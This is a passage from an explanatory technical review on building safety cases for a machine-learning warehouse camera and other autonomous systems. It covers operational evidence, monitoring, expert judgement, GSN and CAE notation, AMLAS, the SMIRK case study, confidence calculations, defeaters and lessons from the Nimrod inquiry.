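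The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, even though the assessor now has more data. This is because the strong prior confidence applied directly to the old version, while the assessor is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the other 20% is the probability that the old version is excellent and the new one is unacceptable. More clean miles with the old version can't rule that out.

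Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a driverless car whose software stays the same when the season changes from winter to summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. In their numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

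A similar exchange rate might apply when the maker moves a vehicle to a brighter warehouse. A software update is harder to argue for, because the maker would need good reason to believe that the new network is no worse. As with the 8-bit conversion, equal accuracy on a test set is not enough.

### Failures that nobody records

The fleet has 40,000 encounters a day, so it passes the 2,995 needed for the camera's own claim in little more than half an hour. Finding out which encounters were misses is harder. A collision is hard to overlook, but when the camera misses someone who then steps aside, its output is the same as if the aisle were empty.

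The smaller the share of collisions that are logged, the weaker the claim. If the maker's records include only 30% of collisions because staff don't report light bumps, 3 million hours without a recorded collision support a claim of at most 3.3 collisions per million hours, instead of 1. The maker can find some of the people the camera misses by adding a laser scanner and saving a short video whenever the scanner detects something person-sized and the camera sends no stop signal. This won't reveal people whom both sensors miss.

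Records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, compare logs that count failures with logs that also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. They ask how long a safety monitor that has just failed for the first time must run without another failure before a cautious assessor regains 95% confidence.

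A finite number of clean decisions is enough to restore the assessor's confidence with the coarse log, but the same assessor may never regain it with the detailed log. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. The assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor practically never raises false alarms and that its few failures are all missed dangers. On that view, the false alarm must have come from a bad monitor. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor cannot make this inference and so reaches a more optimistic conclusion, despite using the data conservatively. The assessor can avoid the deadlock with evidence that even good monitors have at least a small rate of each type of failure.

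Someone also has to decide what the right output would have been. Salako and Muhammad point out that a vehicle braking without incident doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts may have to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't braked. For the warehouse camera, a saved image usually shows whether a person was there.

### Alarms on the device

Since the camera can't detect its own misses, engineers usually monitor signs that misses have become more likely. One sign is drift, a gradual change in the inputs, for example as a lens ages or people start wearing winter coats. Suppose the network normally reports low confidence for 5% of the people it detects, or 4 of the 80 one vehicle encounters in a day. The maker could set an alarm for days with 10 or more low-confidence detections. If encounters are independent, chance alone would trigger the alarm on about 0.65%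 of days for each vehicle, or about three false alarms a day across 500 vehicles.

This alarm can also miss errors the network makes with confidence. If the network gives people in a new dark uniform a score near zero, they are not counted as uncertain detections, and the alarm does not go off. In the position paper *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, which has no experiments of its own, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) warn that a network can remain overconfident while its accuracy falls. They also expect failures to cluster in short periods, such as a spell of low light, which a monthly average would hide. They recommend reporting the worst interval as well.

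Sensors can directly detect some inputs outside the operating conditions. For example, the light sensor that stops the vehicle in the dark can also record how often darkness occurs. That record helps the maker estimate the share of use outside the tested conditions, which Kläs and colleagues' method requires. This approach doesn't work for people who kneel behind pallets, because counting them requires a detector that can recognise them.

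Weak connections also delay the discovery of problems. A vehicle that connects once a week may have had 560 encounters before anyone sees an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, notes that monitoring offers limited protection when people learn of a problem too late or lack the authority to intervene. The camera should therefore be able to stop the vehicle without waiting for instructions.

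A vehicle that reports no events may have had none, or its log may have filled up and overwritten them. The maker should count only hours for which it has a complete log. If it loses 20% of hours, the 749 days become 936. The remaining hours may still be unrepresentative, because the tall metal shelves that block the radio signal may also block the light.

Pittorino and Roveri propose devices that adapt to changing conditions, for example by recalibrating or updating part of their network. They accept that a fixed network can be adequate in tightly controlled settings, such as factory inspection under stable lighting. Adaptation might reduce misses, but it would make it much harder to accumulate enough operating hours across the fleet. If all 500 vehicles updated their networks separately, they would become 500 different systems. One vehicle driving 8 hours a day would need about 1,025 years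 to collect 3 million hours, and its network would keep changing in the meantime.

### Records of the development process

Process evidence includes records of where the training images came from, who checked the labels and which standards the project followed. Other evidence often depends on it. For example, a held-out test score can't show whether the developers used the test images during development, but a log of who opened the images, and when, might. A digital fingerprint of the network file can show that the version in the vehicles is the one that passed the tests.

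*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to organise such records and illustrates it with a driverless regional train. The developers list everything that commonly goes wrong with AI components, such as inaccurate labels or poor robustness. They break each concern down until they can write a requirement that is either met or not. Some requirements are thresholds for measurements. For poor design choices, where no measurement fits, the requirement might be that a given number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the documented reasons for the design.

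For the warehouse camera, one such requirement might be that two people checked every label. Meeting it makes wrong labels less likely, but both reviewers could overlook the same half-hidden person, and even perfectly labelled data may include no images of people kneeling. The same process can also produce different products, such as Rane's two 8-bit builds of the same network, and process records can't show which of two such builds misses fewer people. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence about the whole system, and want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the results together.

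Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, as guidance for building convincing safety claims. It adapts and extends two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous their work has to be. ISO 21448 covers harm from functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken.

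ISO published the specification in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it must convert or withdraw within six years. Salako and Muhammad still cited it in that form in August 2026. The specification doesn't apply to warehouse vehicles, but the maker could follow it voluntarily. A good conformance record would then show, for example, that the maker had used synthetic edge cases to look for gaps in its data. Another maker could conform equally well but find fewer gaps, or have a worse camera.

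Turning such records into a failure rate would require data on how often systems with similar records had failed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods hadn't given trustworthy results. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini list a more rigorous use of process evidence among the field's research needs. Until the failure data exist, people have to judge how much a good process should raise their confidence.

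### Expert judgement

Conservative Bayesian inference depends on judgement in the same way. Somebody has to decide whether 90% is a fair prior confidence and whether an update is likely to be no worse than the previous version. Judgement is also unavoidable when the maker decides whether next year's warehouses will resemble this year's. In other cases, it only replaces a missing measurement. The maker could ask experts how often people kneel in the aisles, but two weeks of ceiling video would be better evidence.

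Engineers can collect judgements more carefully than by asking for a number in a meeting. A typical procedure has these steps:

1. The organiser defines the quantity so precisely that a later observation could settle it, for example the share of encounters next year in which the person is kneeling.
2. Each expert reads the same evidence and privately gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
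3. The experts compare their reasons, which often shows that they had different situations in mind.
4. Each expert revises the estimate privately, and the organiser records the reasons along with the numbers.

Salako and Muhammad describe a variation for failure rates, in which experts consider possible test outcomes and rate how much each would surprise them. For example, an engineer who claims 90% confidence in the camera but wouldn't be surprised by five misses next week should probably lower the 90%. Nuclear safety has long used formal methods like these for eliciting expert judgement. The American NUREG-1150 risk assessments applied them to quantities that experiments and analysis couldn't settle. The methods are meant to make judgements transparent and less biased, but they can't guarantee that the judgements are right. If several values remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend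 repeating the calculation with each.

An expert is well calibrated if statements made with 90% confidence turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Psychologists have often found that people, including experts, are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. An organiser can check for this by asking questions to which they already know the answers. On 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. Such an expert would score 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 attempts, so a score of 12 is unlikely to be bad luck.

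This kind of overconfidence could lead the maker to underestimate the necessary time. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that the vehicle meets its engineering goal, but their similar judgements have been right only 70% of the time. Using 70% in the formula raises the necessary time from 208 days to 583. Even that correction is uncertain, because experts who do well on questions with known answers may still be poor judges of a failure rate of one in 10 million hours, since they rarely get feedback on such rates.

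## How a safety case turns evidence into an argument

A staged test, a fault-injection campaign and a timing proof each support a different statement about the warehouse camera. The maker has to supply the reasoning that leads from those statements to the claim that the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing so that a sceptical reader can check it for mistakes.

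British regulators took up safety cases after a committee on workplace safety criticised detailed rules in the 1970s. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee objected that companies followed the rules without thinking and missed other ways to reduce risk, and that new rules took so long to pass that many were soon out of date. Under the safety case approach, the company that creates a risk has to identify the hazards, choose controls and explain why the controls are adequate. Regulators later extended the approach to offshore oil and gas, and to railways.

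### Two notations

Engineers can write a safety case as ordinary text, but long ones are hard to follow, so they often draw a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. It has six main elements:

- A goal is a claim.
- A strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one.
- A solution is a piece of evidence.
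- Context gives the scope or definitions that a goal depends on.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of strategy.

The other main notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from the London consultancy Adelard and is named after its three elements. Newer versions add a side claim, which states the conditions under which a step in the argument is valid.

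Here is a fragment of the camera's timing argument in GSN:

- Goal: The network's answer always arrives within 100 milliseconds.
  - Context: The final 8-bit program runs alone on the camera's processor.
  - Assumption: The timing model of the processor is correct.
  - Strategy: Find the slowest path through the program and bound its running time.
    - Justification: The analysis covers every possible path.
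    - Goal: No path takes longer than 95 milliseconds.
      - Solution: The timing analysis report.

The same fragment in CAE looks like this:

- Claim: The network's answer always arrives within 100 milliseconds.
  - Argument: If the slowest path meets the deadline, every path does.
    - Side claim: The program runs alone, the timing model is correct and the analysis covers every path.
    - Claim: No path takes longer than 95 milliseconds.
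      - Evidence: The timing analysis report.

The two versions have nearly the same content, but in CAE the timing model is part of a claim that somebody can be asked to support, while in GSN it is an assumption that a reader may overlook. Graydon and Holloway say that the exact meaning of GSN's context element is unclear, which matters when someone tries to work out how far a wrong context weakens a goal.

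### From hazards to claims

A safety case starts from the hazards. The warehouse vehicle might keep moving towards a person, or brake hard for no reason and drop its load on somebody. For each hazard, engineers look for causes, set an acceptable rate for the harm, and divide that rate among the parts of the system.

Suppose the maker will accept one collision in a million hours, or one in 10 million encounters. It could meet this limit if the camera misses 1 person in 1,000, a separate laser scanner misses 1 in 100 of those people, and 1 in 100 of the people both sensors miss fails to step aside. The camera's target of 1 miss in 1,000 comes from splitting the collision limit across these three conditions.

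The scanner's detection rate has to be for people the camera misses, not people in general. A black coat reflects little light and may hide its wearer from both sensors. A scanner that detects 99% of all people could therefore do much worse with the few the camera misses.

The maker writes the camera's target as the top claim of the camera's safety case, which becomes one branch of the vehicle's safety case. The maker then divides this claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

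### The warehouse camera's case

A rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 100 misses per 100,000 encounters, which are divided among the subclaims below. The maker has staged 7,600 encounters, slightly more than the 7,500 calculated earlier, because a small part of the allowance now goes to memory faults. After each piece of evidence, "Open" marks the step that the evidence does not settle.

- Claim 1: In use, the camera misses a person in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000.
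  - Context: The stated operating conditions, the final 8-bit network and the tested model of processor.
  - Argument: Misses from all sources add up to at most 99.8 per 100,000 encounters.
  - Claim 1.1: Under the operating conditions, the test records support a limit of 39.4 misses per 100,000 encounters.
    - Evidence (test): The complete vehicle went through 7,600 staged encounters with no recorded miss. Open: whether staged encounters resemble real ones. Only about 380 involved a half-hidden person, so the limit for such people is about 0.8%.
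    - Evidence (proof): For each of 5,000 images, changing every pixel by up to two brightness levels never removes the detection. Open: whether this holds for any other image.
    - Evidence (process): A digital fingerprint shows that the vehicles carry the network file from the tests. Open: whether a new driver or processor would change the file's output.
  - Claim 1.2: Wrong test records hide at most 40 misses per 100,000 encounters.
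    - Evidence (process and judgement): Two people judged every recording separately, and the maker estimates that both are wrong at most once in 2,500 recordings. Open: whether both would overlook the same late stop.
  - Claim 1.3: Late answers cause no misses.
    - Evidence (timing): The network's running time has a proven bound of 95 milliseconds, and the deadline is 100. Open: whether the timing model of the processor is correct.
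    - Evidence (proof): In all 44 states of the braking monitor, the brakes come on after ten checks without a valid answer. Open: whether the program in the vehicle matches the model that the tool checked.
    - Evidence (proof): The vehicle stops in time if the camera detects an approaching person 3.2 metres away. Open: whether the brakes are strong enough on the worst floor. A wet floor could raise the distance to 5.7 metres.
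  - Claim 1.4: Memory faults cause at most 0.4 misses per 100,000 encounters.
    - Evidence (fault injection): Of 9,604 injected bit flips, 192 were critical. The supplier expects one flip per 100,000 hours, and the camera reloads its weights daily. Open: what happens when several bits flip at once or the power supply fails.
  - Claim 1.5: Encounters outside the operating conditions add at most 20 misses per 100,000 encounters.
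    - Evidence (field data and judgement): Experts used two weeks of ceiling video to estimate that at most 1 encounter in 5,000 falls outside the conditions. Open: whether the estimate is right, since two weeks contain only 2,800 encounters.
  - Claim 1.6: The camera stays within its limit after release.
    - Evidence (field data): In one day, the fleet's laser scanners revealed 20 camera misses in 40,000 encounters, or 1 in 2,000. Open: how many people both sensors missed.

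The limits add up to 39.4 + 40 + 0.4 + 20 = 99.8, which leaves almost no margin. More than half of the total comes from wrong records and unusual encounters, so a better network might not help the maker most. If more careful reviewing halved the errors in the records, about 5,030 clean encounters would be enough instead of 7,600.

At the first release, the maker can offer for claim 1.6 only a plan for collecting the data and a rule for withdrawing the camera if the results are bad.

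### AMLAS, a method for machine learning components

The camera's case contains almost nothing about how the maker trained the network. Researchers at York developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which covers training in detail. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS's six stages. In each stage, developers produce artefacts, such as datasets and test results, and use them to fill in the blanks in an argument pattern, a reusable GSN template.

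| Stage | Main artefacts | What the argument pattern has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; the component's safety requirements | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment, both as developed and as deployed |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements for the machine learning model; results of validating them | The model's requirements express the original safety requirements correctly, and the model meets them for performance and robustness |
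| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | The model; development log; internal test results | The model passes the internal tests, and its type, parameters and development process are appropriate |
| 5. Verification | Verification results; justification of the verification data | Independent tests, proofs or both show that the model meets each requirement |
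| 6. Deployment | Log of assumptions; platform specification and validation report; integration test plan and results | Differences in hardware or software do no harm, the installed component passes its tests, and someone manages broken assumptions during use |

The stages run alongside development, and a bad result in one can send developers back to another. For example, if the camera failed too often with half-hidden people in stage 5, the maker might return to stage 3 and collect more images of them.

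Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as their example. One safety requirement is that it correctly detects a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. In stage 2 they turn this and two other requirements into a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This step needs a lot of care because average precision can hide serious damage, as Qutub and colleagues found when they flipped bits in object detectors. Paterson and colleagues say that developers have to show that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements, and they list how to define precise metrics among the method's open questions.

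Stage 6 is especially relevant to edge AI. In the example, the target device needs a lightweight software library that quantises the network, so Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification on that device.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it. It covers only the machine learning component, so the maker would still need a safety case for the brakes, the scanner and the vehicle as a whole.

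### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains a complete safety case that follows an earlier version of AMLAS. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, so it is similar to the warehouse camera. It exists only in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. The safety case needed 34 artefacts even though they chose very easy operating conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour.

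SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. This can also be fatal, and the driver can't counteract it.

When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes this check and satisfies some simple rules. The table shows the results on 208,884 simulated images not used in training.

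| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with at least two misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections. The check fixes this, but at close range it also makes SMIRK miss about 18 times as many pedestrians.

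The results for each type of person suggest why. These images showed a simulated businesswoman, child and construction worker. Across all distances, the check added 2,762 misses, 2,546 of them for the construction worker. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the check probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object. A warehouse is full of people in work clothes, so its camera could easily have the same problem.

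SMIRK also did badly on partly hidden pedestrians. It detected 84% of them without the check and 78% with it, but they appeared in only about 0.5% of the images, so they barely affected the totals.

The fourth requirement is also stated inconsistently. In the list of requirements, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may have more than one miss, but the table of results sets the limit at 3%. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, so it meets the limit in the table but not the one in the list. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but readers can find it only because Borg and colleagues published both the requirements and the evidence.

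They then tested the whole system in simulated traffic, using 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance and direction, chosen to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second.

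Both collisions counted as passes because the requirement was for SMIRK to start braking. Under the warehouse maker's definition they would be misses, since no signal went out early enough for the vehicle to stop. Because Borg and colleagues chose the scenarios for coverage, 25 passes don't measure the failure rate in ordinary driving.

SMIRK also didn't brake for any of the simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, that Borg and colleagues put in its path. This is fairly weak evidence about ghost braking on a real road. As they point out, a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it, so SMIRK was never tested with a plastic bag or a deer.

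### Confidence in several claims at once

Suppose an argument has three subclaims, all of which must be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. The assessor can be sure of only 85% confidence in all three together. Each subclaim has a 5% chance of being false, and in the worst case these chances never overlap, so the chance that at least one subclaim is false is 15%. For any number of subclaims,

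*P*(all true) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

where each *d* is the doubt about one subclaim. If the three subclaims are independent, the result is 0.95³, or 85.7%, which is hardly better. If they can only be false together, it is 95%.

The camera's case has six subclaims, so 95% confidence in each guarantees only 70% confidence overall. To guarantee 95% overall, the maker needs about 99.2% for each, and the staged test alone would then need about 12,100 clean encounters. Strictly, the maker would first have to combine the test result with a prior. The guarantee is pessimistic, because a camera that does better than its limit in one respect can make up for slightly exceeding its limit in another.

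In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty with a claim about the risk of cyberattacks using a powerful AI model. Their safety case fragment had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about uncertain future events.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding up doubts as a general method, because it always produces very low confidence in the top claim. They instead recommend choosing the calculation according to how the subclaims relate. The table shows the results for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

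| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before, which raises confidence in the later two to 89% and 95% | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3 | 85% |
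| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%. Choosing a row is itself a judgement, and it can matter far more than choosing between 85% and 90% for a subclaim.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Another way to assess an argument is to look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why part of it might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

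- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, a warehouse video might show the camera missing one person after another.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the people who judged the test recordings knew that one more miss would delay the product.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning from evidence to claim. If the same five colleagues staged all 7,600 encounters, the records may be perfect and still show little about anyone else.

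In eliminative argumentation, engineers write such doubts into the case and try to remove them one by one. Confidence grows as fewer doubts remain unanswered. The answers can have defeaters too. If the maker answers the third doubt by hiring 60 actors, a reviewer may object that actors who know about the test walk more predictably than tired staff. A branch ends where no reasonable doubt remains, as with the addition of the camera's five limits, which is only arithmetic.

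People struggle to think of good objections to their own work. Barrett and colleagues recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses language models to search for defeaters, which could at least give the maker a longer list to start from.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's revised approach to assurance cases. According to the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), existing cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. In the revised approach, subclaims should logically imply the claim above them wherever possible, and any conditions go into side claims where reviewers can examine them.

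Assessors first check that the logic is valid and that the evidence supports the lowest-level claims. They then search for defeaters, and the developers must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The argument must be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change its conclusion. Assessors calculate probabilities only after these checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow small doubts to remain, but developers have to keep track of how many there are. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when 100 would not be. For the camera, the doubt about braking on a wet floor is much too serious to leave open. The maker could measure braking on a wet floor, or exclude wet floors from the operating conditions and find a way to detect them.

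### The dispute over confidence figures

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the exercise.

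One technique gives each claim a score for how well the evidence supports it. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards, and the overall score was 0.80. They then replaced the good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence. The score fell only to 0.77, and the argument still passed. When they described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08 and the argument failed.

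Another technique gave 86% confidence that a system was safe even when the assessor had only 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% raised the result only to 90%. An assessor who has almost no confidence that the list is complete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence in favour of the techniques, only one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. Neither showed that the calculated figures were right. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until someone does this, they see no justification for relying on such a figure when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

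Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these counterexamples. This seems partly right, because the method's logical check avoids them but its formula does not. Suppose a system has 21 equally serious hazards, and an assessor is 95% confident that the developers have controlled each of the first 20 but only 5% confident about the last. The formula for separate shares of the risk gives an average of 90.7%, which hides the low confidence about the last hazard, just as the older technique did. But an assessor who follows Assurance 2.0 would reject the case before calculating the average, because one subclaim is unsupported.

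The formula handles the regrouping problem as long as the weights reflect each hazard's risk. If 19 hazards become one, that one gets their combined weight, and the average stays the same.

In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby combine two sources of evidence that a program has no unreachable code. Testing provides 95% confidence, and an analysis of the code provides 90%. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are independent, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although the second method found nothing wrong. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the assessor would still have the 95% from testing, so the final figure should be at least that high.

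They use such a figure to compare arguments and find weak points, and don't want anyone to approve a system because of it. In one of their invented examples, a faulty program has a 33% chance of passing its tests, largely because the method for judging test results is poor. Requiring a specification that is easier to test against lowers the chance to 13%. They admit they "plucked from the air" the probabilities behind these results, but the exercise still shows where an improvement would help most. The warehouse maker might similarly find that reviewing the recordings better would save thousands of staged encounters.

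They also defend using numbers because words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they also cite the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

In practice, the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. NCC Group (2024), which Adelard is now part of, explains in its slides that the probabilities are meant to help explore trade-offs, not to decide whether the system is adequately safe. The evaluators judge that themselves in a written statement, based on the case and other relevant documents.

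## How safety cases have fared in practice

Most of the evidence on how well safety cases work comes from accidents, interviews and published examples, and very little comes from experiments.

### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry into the wider causes, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

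The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified this hazard. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems handed over its part, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, but the ministry's team believed the work was complete. QinetiQ agreed to the handover without having read the reports.

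Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The Royal Air Force had added the refuelling equipment in the 1980s, so the earlier years provided little evidence about this hazard. The warehouse maker restarts its count after a software update for the same reason.

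The warehouse camera's safety case could go wrong in the same way. Nearly every piece of evidence in it leaves a question unanswered. If the maker sells the vehicle without answering those questions, the case will still look complete to anyone who only checks that each claim has some evidence.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, involve the people who operate the equipment, and rename them "risk cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases. The paper uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

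An inquiry like this can explain how one safety case failed, but it can't show how often they fail. Inquiries follow accidents, so they don't count the times a safety case led to a safer design, such as a rerouted pipe.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

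An engineer who has to support the claim about the warehouse camera might stage another thousand encounters like the first thousand. One who has to find a way for the vehicle to hit someone might instead go to the warehouse at closing time and look for a person in a dark coat.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists. They reply that authors can write defeaters into the case and independent reviewers can attack it. There is some evidence that searching for defeaters helps. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) quotes a practitioner whose organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. The first time the team searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is only one person's recollection, and it also partly supports Leveson, because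 the earlier safety cases had missed these problems.

Defeaters don't remove the bias completely. People writing a safety case can fill it with doubts they already know how to answer, and the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed complained that there is no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Independent review isn't enough on its own either, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser. A reviewer is useful only if they read the case, have time to think about it and can reject it without losing the next contract.

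### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, in industries including cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power. The interviewees averaged 16 years of experience in assurance. All 19 had relied on review by colleagues or outsiders to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only five described a review in which someone checks at each step of the argument whether the lower claims support the higher one.

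Only two respondents had used a quantitative method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. Some felt that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. The amount of work is another obstacle. One method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. For an industrial case with about 500 elements, somebody would have to choose and defend roughly 1,500 to 2,000 numbers.

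When asked why they wrote assurance cases, 12 respondents mentioned standards, regulations or contracts, and 12 mentioned wanting to set out the argument in an orderly way. Only six had used an assessment of confidence to help decide whether to deploy a system. Using one for communication, such as telling managers how far the case had progressed, was much more common. This is a little worrying, since the main purpose of a safety case is to justify the decision to deploy. But the people who write or review a case may not be present when a manager makes that decision.

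Seventeen of the 19 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three also described projects where it had done harm. This is encouraging, but the respondents do this work for a living. Diemert and colleagues found them through their own professional contacts and excluded anyone who had never worked on an assurance case, so the sample would not have included an engineer who had considered safety cases and decided against them.

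Some of the findings agree with older studies. In 2008, Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at Swedish car companies, who expected safety cases to help with communication but worried about the extra work. Sixteen years later, 13 of the 19 practitioners named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Structured notations, however, have probably become more common. Practitioners in a 2012 survey rarely used diagrams such as GSN, whereas 17 of the same 19 practitioners had experience with a structured notation. The two samples are too different for an exact comparison.

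### Weaknesses in the arguments

A mapping study sorts the research on a subject to find out what it covers. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners*, did this for weaknesses in assurance cases, by which they mean insufficient evidence, insufficient knowledge or gaps in reasoning. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* lists four of their categories, all of which could affect the warehouse camera:

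- Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. A camera that is slightly too unreliable could still get through 7,600 staged encounters without a miss.
- Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The maker doesn't know how well the brakes work on the worst floor, but could measure it.
- Ontological uncertainty comes from possibilities that nobody has thought of, so the maker can't give an example.
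- Argument uncertainty comes from flaws in the reasoning, such as treating the same five colleagues as a sample of everyone who works in warehouses.

Statistical methods for calculating sample sizes deal only with the first of these. The Nimrod's open hazards were an example of the second, because BAE Systems could have investigated them.

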